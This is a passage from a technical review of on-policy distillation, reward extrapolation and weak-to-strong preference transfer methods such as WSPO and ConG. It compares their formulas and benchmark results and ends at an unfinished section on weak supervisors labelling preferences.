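On-policy distillation is a more practical use of pairs whose training differs. A student model writes responses, a better teacher model assigns a probability to each token in them, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In symbols, it minimises KL(π_θ ‖ π_T), where π_θ is the student and π_T is the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this involves a likelihood ratio. Adding and subtracting the log-probability of any third model π_ref gives

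−KL(π_θ ‖ π_T) = E[log(π_T / π_ref)] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over the student's own responses. The right-hand side is the standard tuning objective with β = 1, and the reward is the log-likelihood ratio of the teacher to the reference model. The teacher doesn't have to descend from the reference, and the two can differ in size. In ordinary distillation the choice of reference makes no difference, because its log-probabilities cancel.

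The choice starts to matter when a scaling factor λ multiplies the reward:

maximise λ E[log(π_T / π_ref)] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the best student then satisfies

log π_θ = log π_T + (λ − 1)(log π_T − log π_ref)

The student copies the teacher when λ = 1. When λ is above 1, which Yang, Liu and colleagues call reward extrapolation, the student moves past the teacher, further from the reference. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.2, λ = 1.25 raises the student's target to about 0.48 before rescaling. The formula is the same as O'Brien and Lewis's combined score for contrastive decoding, with λ − 1 in place of their weight w. As in contrastive decoding, only a small weight worked well.

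In the main experiment, the pair came from the same model and differed only in later training. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained two teachers from Qwen3-4B using reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on scores for its own outputs. One teacher's training gave a point for each correct answer to a mathematics problem, and the other's gave a point for each program that passed its tests. The original Qwen3-4B was both the student and the reference. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics and three code benchmarks.

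| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

With extrapolation, the student slightly outperformed its teacher in both subjects. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. The students also wrote longer responses as λ grew. Yang, Liu and colleagues suspect that a length bias in the ratio causes this.

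They argue that the teacher's training hadn't simply stopped too early, because another 100 steps of RL raised its mathematics score only to 46.9. But after 1,200 steps in total, the mathematics teacher reached 51.9, and a student trained from it with λ = 1.25 reached 52.2. The student's lead in mathematics had shrunk from 2.0 points to 0.3, though its lead in code did not shrink. In mathematics at least, extrapolation seems to have been mostly a substitute for more RL that took less compute.

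### Replacing the denominator

If the teacher is larger than the student, there are two obvious choices of reference, the student's starting model and the teacher's own model from before RL. The log-ratio to the student's starting model has two parts:

log(π_T / π_student base) = log(π_T / π_teacher base) + log(π_teacher base / π_student base)

The first part is the change that RL made to the teacher. The second is the difference between the two base models before RL. If RL raised a token's log-probability by 2, but the larger base model already gave it a log-probability 3 lower than the smaller one did, the sum is −1, and extrapolation makes the token less likely even though RL made it more likely. Yang, Liu and colleagues' reward correction removes the second part by using the teacher's own base model as the denominator.

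The uncorrected ratio still helped. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and the student's starting model as the reference, λ = 1.25 raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average mathematics score from 23.1 to 25.4 and a 4-billion-parameter student's from 42.6 to 45.3. Yang, Liu and colleagues had no pre-RL version of that teacher, so they tested the correction with their own 4-billion-parameter teachers and the 1.7-billion-parameter student. The correction consistently outperformed uncorrected extrapolation in both mathematics and code. The evidence for it comes from one student and two closely related teachers, in a model family where the second part of the ratio was probably already small.

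To apply the correction, a developer needs the teacher's pre-RL checkpoint, which isn't always public, and must score every response with a larger reference model. In this test the reference had 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion, so scoring with it took more than twice the computation.

The same ratio appears in later distillation methods. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a variant in which the reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus that of the SFT checkpoint from which RL produced the teacher. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) warns that a student trained on such a ratio alone ends up putting all its probability at each step on the single token with the highest ratio. The reward doesn't depend on the student, so training keeps changing the student even after it matches the teacher. The paper proposes subtracting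 the student's average reward and ignoring the ratio wherever it conflicts with ordinary distillation.

*Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) similarly splits the teacher-to-student log-ratio into two parts, teacher to base model and base model to student. It then compares how large a training update each part produces. A developer could use this comparison to see how much of the signal comes from the teacher's training and how much from differences that existed before it.

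### Limiting extreme ratios

A single λ amplifies every token's ratio equally, including the most extreme ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues blame this for the instability at λ = 1.5, since some tokens have very large ratios for reasons unrelated to quality. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, gave each token its own factor:

λ_t = 1 + γ q_t

The 1 keeps ordinary distillation as it was, and γ q_t controls only the amplification. The weight q_t depends on how far apart the teacher and the student are on that token:

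q_t = exp(−(e^x − x − 1) / 0.007), where x = log π_T − log π_θ

If the student and teacher agree exactly, q_t is 1. If the teacher's log-probability is 0.1 higher, q_t is about 0.48, and if it is 0.2 higher, q_t is about 0.05. The method therefore amplifies almost only tokens whose student log-probability is already close to the teacher's. The student begins as a copy of the reference model, so at the start of training a token with an extreme teacher–reference ratio also has an extreme x and gets no amplification. The plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding discards implausible tokens, whereas this method still uses them for ordinary distillation.

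The other factor, γ, is the same for every response in a batch. It falls when the weighted ratios are large, and it can't exceed 1. Sun and colleagues repeated the single-teacher experiments with Qwen3-4B and also trained one student from both teachers at once.

| Training | Mathematics, one teacher | Code, one teacher | Mathematics, both teachers | Code, both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 46.28 | 62.55 | 46.43 | 61.99 |
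| λ = 1.25 | 47.47 | 61.72 | 46.98 | 62.90 |
| REOPD | 47.66 | 63.45 | 47.01 | 63.32 |

With a single code teacher, λ = 1.25 did worse than plain distillation, the opposite of Yang, Liu and colleagues' result. The best fixed value there was 1.5, which scored 63.60, slightly above REOPD. REOPD's main benefit is that developers don't have to search for λ in each new setting.

Its advantage in mathematics is too small to mean much. An ablation that fixed γ at 0, which makes the method identical to plain distillation, scored 46.48, while the table lists plain distillation at 46.28. Two runs of the same method therefore differed by as much as REOPD and λ = 1.25 did.

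Sun and colleagues identify the token weight as the key component because accuracy fell to 43.39 without it. But with γ fixed at 0.25, removing the weight lowered accuracy only from 47.66 to 47.47 (the λ = 1.25 run). The weight probably matters most when amplification is strong, as in the full method, where γ rose almost to its limit of 1.

Very negative log-ratios of teacher to student probability can also disrupt distillation. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is about −11.5, and that token can outweigh many ordinary ones. *SAVOR* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, TOP-D, which compares the student with a mixture of the student's and the teacher's probabilities. With equal shares, the log-ratio of the mixture to the student can't fall below about −0.69.

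### Whether the models need a common ancestor

The identity behind reward correction also applies to human preferences. The log-ratio of a preference-tuned model to an unrelated model is the change made by tuning plus the difference between the tuned model's own base and the unrelated model. The two models therefore don't strictly need a common ancestor, but without one, the effect of tuning has to be large enough to outweigh the other differences between them.

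The likelihood ratio often doesn't track human preferences when the two models differ in training data or ancestry, as Lambert and colleagues found with a mismatched reference model. Xu and colleagues advise taking both models from one family, and Fang and colleagues' results with different teachers are consistent with that advice. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with plain distillation and with extrapolation. Before training, the model averaged 25.02% on six mathematics benchmarks.

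| Teacher | Plain distillation | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.87 | 47.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 43.15 | 44.97 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 50.65 | 44.40 |

The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher isn't descended from the student's starting model, and extrapolation still helped, so belonging to the same family may be enough. With MiMo as the teacher, extrapolation lowered the score by more than six points. Plain distillation from MiMo gave the best result in that column, so the student could learn from an unrelated teacher, and the drop came from amplifying the difference between the teacher and the reference. If the reference was the student's starting model, as in Yang, Liu and colleagues' default, that difference included everything that separates MiMo from Qwen. However, MiMo is only one teacher, and its training differed from that of the Qwen3 teachers in more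 than ancestry.

When two models share an ancestor, the ratio between them shows what the later training changed, and whether people would welcome that change depends on what the training rewarded. A common ancestor therefore doesn't make the ratio a measure of quality either. Fang and colleagues also compared Qwen3-1.7B with its own pretrained base, and style tokens had 4.1 times the average log-ratio of mathematical ones, a higher multiple than with the larger teacher. The altered copy of Gemma was identical to the original before its extra training, and the ratio between them picked out words about authority.

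Fang and colleagues' method combines both kinds of pair. The student's ratio to its own base sets the size of each update, and the update is applied only if the teacher's ratio to the student has the same sign after the average is subtracted from both ratios. With MiMo as the teacher, the student reached 59.29%, well above plain distillation. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher's setup, removing the teacher's check made the student collapse into replies of 5 to 13 tokens and score zero on every benchmark. An unrelated model can thus help determine the direction of an update even when the size of its disagreement is misleading.

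These distillation results concern correct answers in mathematics and code, and only indirectly what people prefer. Style differences are a distraction when only the final answer counts, but people comparing chat replies also care about tone and layout. A ratio dominated by style might therefore predict their choices better than it predicts correctness, or it might just favour one developer's habits. Even a good teacher's likelihood doesn't always agree with correctness. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes students that find correct solutions the teacher would rarely write, and teachers that give a high probability to a student's wrong solution. Its method learns only from correct responses that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and incorrect ones that the teacher rates as less likely. A program can check correctness in mathematics, but the equivalent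 check for preferences would require the human judgements that the ratio was meant to replace.

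## A small tuned pair guiding a larger model

Tuning a large model costs much more than tuning a small one. A developer could tune only a small model, measure the change with the likelihood ratio between its tuned and untuned versions, and apply the same change to a large model. Reward correction also uses the ratio of a tuned teacher to its untuned version, but that teacher is larger than the student, whereas both models in this pair are weaker than the target model.

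### The transfer formula

Suppose a developer tunes a weak model on a reward r with penalty constant β. At the exact optimum, as in the DPO derivation, r equals β times the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability for a response to the untuned model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Now use this reward to tune a strong model, π_start, with its own penalty constant λ. The optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ). Substituting for r and dropping the prompt term gives

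π_target(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · (π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x))^α, where α = β/λ

The symbol ∝ means equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. With α = 1, this is exactly the model we would get by tuning the strong model on the same reward with the same penalty. A larger α corresponds to a weaker penalty, and α = 0 leaves the strong model unchanged.

Real tuning doesn't reach the optimum. But Christian and colleagues pointed out that for any two models, some reward would turn one into the other, so the formula still transfers whatever reward separates the two weak models. If the weak models' log-ratio is a preference term k·h plus a remainder e, the formula applies α times both to the target, so a large α amplifies the error as much as the preference.

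Nobody can compute the formula over every possible response, so most methods apply it one token at a time. This is an approximation, because the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one then depends on the preceding tokens. These methods also score each token only by its own ratio, not by the continuations it leads to.

### How shared errors cancel

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three first tokens are possible. "Canberra" is correct, "Sydney" is wrong, and "Which" starts another quiz question instead of an answer. The probabilities are invented.

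| First token | Strong model | Weak, untuned | Weak, tuned | Weak ratio | Target, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| Which | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Tuning made the weak model more likely to answer the question but didn't correct its error about which city is the capital. Before and after tuning, it assigns "Sydney" five times the probability of "Canberra". Because the error is the same in both versions, it cancels in the ratio of tuned to untuned probability, which is 1.6 for both cities. The target therefore keeps the strong model's preference for "Canberra" and becomes more likely to answer the question. A strong model that imitated the tuned weak model would answer "Sydney" 80% of the time.

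Errors that tuning introduces don't cancel. Suppose the tuned weak model instead gives "Canberra" 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.86, so that the ratios are 1.0 and 1.72. The target still gives "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" with α = 1, about 57% to 39%, but with α = 2 it gives "Sydney" the higher probability, about 54% to 46%.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of transfer and called it emulated fine-tuning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same log-ratio in weak-to-strong search to guide a large model as it generates text. Neither method changes the large model's weights, so the small pair has to run alongside it for every response. Later methods avoid this by training the large model on the small pair's signal.

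### Weak-to-strong preference optimisation

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, trained the target so that its own log-ratio to its starting model matches the weak pair's. The method, WSPO, minimises the average of

(1/|y|) · [γ log(π_θ(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) − log(π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x))]²

where π_θ is the model in training, |y| is the length of the response and γ is 1/α. If the weak log-ratio for a response is 2 and γ is 0.5, the loss is zero when the target's log-probability for that response has risen by 4. Unlike DPO's loss, this one needs only one response per prompt.

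The transfer formula includes a scaling factor for each prompt. This factor cancels in DPO, which compares two responses to the same prompt, but not in WSPO's loss, which uses only one. Zhu and colleagues argue that training will bring the factor close to 1, where it has no effect. But training can't change the factor, because it depends only on the strong starting model and the two weak models, which all stay fixed.

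The problem grows with α, and Zhu and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.1, which makes α equal to 10. In the example about Australia, minimizing the loss would then require multiplying the probability of "Canberra" by 1.6 to the power of 10, or about 110, which would give an impossible probability of 55. WSPO therefore moves the target model toward the distribution the formula describes without reaching it.

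It still worked well in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. They tuned small Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 models with DPO on UltraFeedback, then paired each tuned model with its pre-DPO version. The table gives Arena-Hard scores, judged by GPT-4o mini. In the first row, both models started as base models that Zhu and colleagues had tuned with SFT. The models in the other rows started as the developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

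| Weak model and target | Weak, before DPO | Weak, after DPO | Target, untrained | Target, DPO | Target, WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B and 7B, own SFT | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B and 7B, Instruct | 2.4 | 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama 1B and 8B, Instruct | 12.6 | 11.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

The weak models' own scores poorly predict how much they improve a larger model. DPO lowered the small Llama model's score by 1.4 points, but the log-ratio between its tuned and untuned versions raised the large model's score by 8.9. A half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was also no better aligned after DPO, but its tuned and untuned pair still raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score from 39.7 to 45.0. A very small model may learn what people prefer but be unable to write answers that reflect it.

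Longer answers explain only part of the gain. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen2 Instruct model's win rate rose by 20.0 points without length correction and by 16.3 points with it. The target's average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning also rose slightly, from 65.5% to 66.6%, while the small Qwen2 Instruct model averaged 50.5%.

WSPO's advantage over running DPO directly on the large model is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues say that a small pair's alignment is amplified in a larger model, but they don't know why. One likely cause is the small value of γ. When they used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's own SFT and DPO versions as the pair, γ = 1 gave an Arena-Hard score of 10.9, about the same as DPO's 11.2. Lowering γ to 0.1 raised the score to 15.3. These scores come from a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B. Amplifying DPO's effect therefore helps, but not enough to explain the score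 of 27.7 that the model trained on the small pair received from the same judge.

Most of the signal seems to come from the weak pair rather than the training text. When Zhu and colleagues trained the Qwen2 Instruct model on UltraFeedback's rejected responses instead of the preferred ones, its score still rose from 34.4 to 40.3 with the Qwen2.5-72B judge. Training on the preferred responses raised it to 45.2.

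The kind of tuning that separates the pair also mattered. With Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct as the numerator and its base model as the denominator, WSPO raised the 7-billion-parameter base model only from 7.7 to 9.3. Zhu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the target's lack of SFT, which should have supplied knowledge that a ratio can't. The choice of pair may also have limited the gain, because its ratio includes all the formatting and style that a base model learns when it is tuned into a chat model.

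### Contrastive weak-to-strong generalization

In WSPO, the weak pair scores text that already exists. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has the pair write the text. At each step, its method, ConG, picks the token with the highest value of

(1 − a) log(π_tuned / π_untuned) + a log π_tuned

The method uses the same plausibility constraint as contrastive decoding, with a threshold of 0.1. The weight a, which the paper calls α, is not the exponent in the transfer formula. At a = 1 there is no contrast and the tuned weak model generates the text alone, while at a = 0 only the ratio counts. The researchers chose 0.5 for the Qwen pair and 0.4 for the Llama pair.

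The target is first trained to imitate the pair's responses by supervised fine-tuning. It then writes its own response to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the pair's response to its own. The researchers argue that the pair's response should be better because the target's imitation will be imperfect and have a lower implicit reward on average. But that reward is computed from the weak pair, so it doesn't follow that people would prefer the pair's response.

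The formula also differs from the transfer formula in that the tuned weak model replaces the strong starting model. Because the score is used only to pick the top token, we can divide it by a without changing the choice, which gives the tuned weak model's log-probability plus (1 − a)/a times the log-ratio. In the example about Australia, with a = 0.5, "Sydney" would still beat "Canberra" by five to one, because both get the same ratio and the first term again includes the weak model's error. The second stage could then train a target model that already favors the right answer to prefer the wrong one.

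The method produced large gains. The weak models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each taken before and after DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives the average of four win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and two from Arena-Hard.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the untuned weak model | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Imitating the tuned weak model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
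| WSPO, as rerun for this comparison | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| ConG, first stage only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG, both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Imitating the tuned weak model barely helped. Adding the contrast with the untuned model raised the score by 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama, without any change to the target's training. ConG's text was also generated with a repetition penalty, which may account for some of the gain.

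Scores also rose when human raters did 10% of the evaluation, from 38.3 to 55.2 for Qwen and from 29.4 to 44.1 for Llama. With GPT-5 as the judge, the scores were lower but the methods ranked in the same order. Scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point each, so the weak models' factual errors don't seem to have hurt performance much there.

Length again accounts for part of the improvement. Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21.7 points, or by 10.7 after correcting for length. In one of the paper's examples, the untrained Llama model answers "Who wears short shorts?" with a one-line joke, while the trained one gives two lists of the kinds of people who wear them.

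ConG also needs more supervision than its description suggests. Neither stage of the target's training uses a reward model, but tuning the weak model does. The researchers had the weak model write five responses to each prompt, then used ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, to pick the best and worst for DPO. The pair therefore passes on ArmoRM's preferences, which came from human and machine judgements.

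The targets did best when the weight on the ratio, a, was fairly high, between 0.3 and 0.5. The pair's own text got much lower reward-model scores once a went above 0.5. (One passage in the paper describes the scale in reverse, but these values follow its equation.) In O'Brien and Lewis's experiments, where the models differed in size and the task was mathematics, a weight equivalent to a = 0.5 was already harmful. A ratio whose models differ only in preference tuning can probably take a higher weight on chat prompts because a larger share of it reflects what people like.

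### Why WSPO failed in the comparison

In the ConG comparison, WSPO lowered the scores of both target models, Qwen by 9.6 points and Llama by 8.4. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, it raised every Arena-Hard score they reported. The two studies used slightly different models, but their training setups differed more. Zhu and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) on responses from existing datasets, while the ConG researchers trained for one epoch on responses the weak model had written. The ConG researchers acknowledge that this change lowers WSPO's performance, but defend it as the fairer test of what a target can learn from a weak model without outside text.

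Poor text alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since WSPO still worked on UltraFeedback's rejected responses. The missing scaling factor may explain it. If the tuned weak model wrote the responses, their average log-ratio is the KL divergence between the tuned and untuned models, which is never negative. The loss would then train the target model to make most of this text more likely, and a small γ would amplify the increase. That is close to imitating a weak model, and WSPO's scores in the table are close to those for imitating the untuned weak model. But the researchers changed the text and the number of epochs together, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

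ConG's 27-point lead over WSPO on Qwen therefore applies to one restricted setting. A developer with a suitable set of existing responses has no reason to expect WSPO to fail.

### Weak-to-strong on-policy distillation

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply the transfer formula at each token to create an artificial teacher:

π_teacher(token) ∝ π_start(token) · (π₊(token) / π₋(token))^α

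Here π₊ is the better of two weak models and π₋ is the worse. The target learns by on-policy distillation from a teacher that combines this pair with the strong starting model. Unlike ConG, this method therefore keeps the target's own knowledge in the training signal.

Yu and colleagues call log π₊ − log π₋ the capability reward and argue that it doesn't depend on the absolute competence of the two weak models. The log-ratio is 0.69 whether π₊ and π₋ give a token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.02 and 0.01, so a pair that rarely finds the right step can push the target toward it as strongly as a pair that usually does. If the two weak models are identical, the target doesn't change. The formula doesn't limit the target to the weak models' level.

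They tried three kinds of pair on Qwen3-8B, with its option to reason at length before answering switched off. In the first, π₊ was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning and π₋ was the same model before it. The trained models were the mathematics and code teachers made by Yang, Liu and colleagues. In the second, π₊ was the 4-billion-parameter model without the reinforcement learning and π₋ was a 0.6-billion-parameter model. In the third, both were the 4-billion-parameter model, but π₊ had a correct hint in its prompt and π₋ had a wrong one. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics and three code benchmarks.

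| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| 4B, after RL for the subject | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8B target, untrained | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 8B, plain distillation from the 4B RL model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8B, with the pair 4B after RL over 4B before | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 8B, with the pair 4B over 0.6B | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 8B, with correct over wrong hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

With the RL pair, the target outscored its 4-billion-parameter teacher in mathematics and nearly matched it in code. With plain distillation, the target did not outscore the teacher in mathematics, and training in mathematics slightly lowered its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 26.3 to 25.9. The pair raised that score to 27.0. Scoring with two extra models made each training step 20% slower.

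The pair of untrained models is the more surprising case because both models were worse than the target at everything in the table. This pair helped mostly in mathematics, where gains ranged from 1.4 points on one competition to 11.1 on another. The hint pair had the smallest effect in both subjects. It also needs a correct solution to each problem, so it couldn't replace human preference judgements.

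The pairs also gave high ratios to somewhat different kinds of tokens. Yu and colleagues looked at the 1% of tokens with the highest ratios in 200 solutions. Planning made up 15.7% of these tokens for the RL pair and 12.6% for the size pair, compared with 8.6% of all tokens. Analysing the problem and carrying out the steps made up a larger share for the size pair than for the RL pair.

As in the other methods, the best α was moderate. The main experiments used an α of 1.0 for mathematics and 0.75 for code. Higher values eventually lowered accuracy on most benchmarks.

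### Whether the pair's own skill matters

The algebra behind Yu and colleagues' argument is correct, but it covers only how the formula uses a given ratio, not whether a less competent pair would produce an equally good one. A small model that can't follow a proof can't learn from tuning that a valid proof is better than an invalid one, so its ratio between the two will be close to zero or arbitrary.

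Their experiments don't test this, because π₊ always had 4 billion parameters. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter π₋ with a 1.7-billion-parameter model reduced the gain in mathematics from 6.0 points to 4.7, which supports using a wider gap within the pair when π₊ is fixed.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. They use the same transfer formula, with the log-ratio as a reward for each token the target writes and a KL penalty toward the target's starting model. The scale of a pair's ratio depends on the β used to tune it, which can't be known from the pair alone, so they adjust the penalty during training. They tried two pairs, each a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

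| Model | JustRL pair | QuestA pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model before RL | 28.5 | 61.8 |
| Weak model after RL | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before and after transfer | 48.3 → 58.3 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B, before and after transfer | 56.7 → 63.1 | 56.3 → 61.2 |

The QuestA models were far better at mathematics, but the two pairs improved Qwen3-1.7B by almost the same amount, and R1-Distill-7B gained slightly more from the weaker pair. The JustRL pair also improved Qwen3-4B from 72.5 to 77.6, even though Qwen3-4B started 21 points above the better of the two weak models. When R1-Distill-7B instead imitated the JustRL model directly, its accuracy fell to about 50.

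This is good evidence that absolute competence isn't the main factor. Competence could still have a smaller effect, because the JustRL pair's wider gap (22.8 points against 10.7) may have made up for its lower skill. The results also concern correct answers in mathematics, and a weak model might be less able to learn subtle human preferences between chat replies from tuning.

ConG's gains were larger when a 7-billion-parameter pair trained a 7-billion-parameter target than when a 1.5-billion-parameter pair did. This size effect is compatible with competence dropping out of the transfer formula. Yu and colleagues assume that the weak models affect the target only through their ratio, but in ConG the tuned weak model also generates the text that the target imitates. A better model generates better text, regardless of the ratio.

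### Distance between the pair and the target

The ConG paper attributes the size effect to distance, concluding that a weak model supervises a target better when it is closer to it in capacity. Its comparisons can't separate distance from the pair's own size, because the larger pair did better each time. This held even when the relative distance was similar: a 3-billion-parameter pair improved a 7-billion-parameter target more than a 1.5-billion-parameter pair improved a 3-billion-parameter one, although the weak model was about half the target's size or slightly less in both cases.

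Using a tuned pair from a different model family than the target did little harm. Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.7 with the Llama pair and 52.7 with the Qwen pair, while Llama3-8B scored 42.8 with the Qwen pair and 41.6 with the Llama pair. The large family effects in earlier experiments came from ratios between unrelated models. Here, the two models in the ratio are always versions of each other, and only the target is unrelated.

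WSPO, which keeps the strong starting model in its formula, has conflicting results on the size of the weak pair. On the Qwen2 Instruct target, the 0.5-billion-parameter pair gave 45.0 and the 1.5-billion-parameter pair gave 49.6, which suggests that a closer pair works better. But on the target that started from Zhu and colleagues' own SFT model, the 1.5-billion-parameter pair gave 27.7 and the target's own pair gave only 15.3 with the same judge and the same γ, even though no pair could be closer to the target. Differences in how strongly DPO had changed each weak model could explain both results, since γ multiplies the pair's ratio.

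Keeping the pair and changing the target also varies the distance. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, using the method and both pairs from Feng and colleagues on 93 newer competition problems. The "selected" columns show the gains from training on only a tenth of the tokens in each response.

| Target | Starting accuracy | JustRL pair | JustRL, selected | QuestA pair | QuestA, selected |
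|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3 | +5.1 | +6.3 | +5.2 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 35.6 | +4.9 | +4.9 | +2.0 | +3.0 |

Among the Qwen3 models, larger targets gained less from either pair. But they also started with much higher accuracy, so they had less room to improve. R1-Distill-7B is larger than Qwen3-4B but started almost as low as Qwen3-1.7B, and it gained nearly as much as Qwen3-1.7B from the JustRL pair. This suggests that the target's starting accuracy matters more than its size. R1-Distill-7B gained less from the QuestA pair, perhaps because the JustRL pair began from a smaller model in the same R1-Distill series.

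Zhao and colleagues selected tokens because a log-ratio can be large even when both weak models give a token almost no probability, as with the junk tokens in Christian and colleagues' comparison. At each position, they measured how much the two weak models' predictions differed on the target's candidate tokens, using a quantity related to the KL divergence that stays small when both probabilities are tiny. They kept the 10% of positions with the largest differences. Accuracy improved in seven of the eight combinations and was unchanged in the other. Training only on the positions with the smallest differences made the target worse than before and eventually made it collapse.

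There is no clear sign that selection helps larger targets more, at least up to 8 billion parameters. It added 1.2 and 1.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B with the two pairs, and 0.2 and 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B. Larger targets might be expected to benefit more if they write more text that a small pair would never produce, because distance could then directly harm the results.

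## A weak supervisor labelling preferences for a strong model

The methods so far all take their signal from a pair of models. Ordinary weak-to-strong generalisation uses a single weak model to pick the better response in each comparison, then trains a stronger model on those picks. Nothing cancels the weak model's errors before they reach the training data. In the example about Australia's capital, the weak model's preference for "Sydney" cancelled out of the ratio. Here the same preference produces a wrong label, which the strong model can overcome only with what it learned in pretraining.

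Whether a strong model can become more accurate than its training labels depends on the kind of errors in them. Suppose the weak model labels 75% of comparisons correctly and its mistakes follow no pattern. About three-quarters of the labels in any group of similar comparisons are then right, and a strong model that treats similar comparisons alike will learn the right answer for the whole group. But if all the mistakes come from a preference for longer responses, the strong model can learn that preference too. Pretraining matters because it determines which comparisons the strong model treats as similar.

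### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setup as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. It involves three models. The supervisor is a small model trained on correct labels. The student, which is the target model, is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is a copy of the same large model trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

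PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. The supervisor's accuracy was 64.7%, the student's 77.9% and the ceiling's 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 46%. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and negative when it does worse.

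On language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap between a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4. They recovered particularly little when they trained reward models on ChatGPT's preference data, and they concluded that training on human preferences may scale poorly to models that surpass people.

The best remedy also differed by task. Bootstrapping, in which a chain of increasingly large models passes labels up to the student, worked best for chess puzzles. Generative fine-tuning, which trains the student to predict the text of the task's examples without labels, worked best for reward modelling. This suggests that the student already had knowledge of what makes a good reply, but that it was hard to elicit with weak labels alone. An auxiliary confidence loss worked best for language tasks, and brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5-level performance under the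 GPT-2-level supervisor.

The confidence loss replaces each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's prediction + α · student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives response A a 60% chance of being better and the student gives it 10%. With α = 0.5, the usual value, the target for A falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the student trains toward its own choice, B. This helps only if the student is right. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Lang and colleagues found that the loss raised the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5% when the supervisor was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the loss lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%.

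Predicting preferences may be harder than the language tasks because pretraining prepares a model less directly for it. Internet text contains the answers to many science questions, but it contains less information about which of two acceptable replies a particular group of annotators would choose. Preference labels are also noisier, so even a perfect student couldn't match all of them.

### The same student under two supervisors

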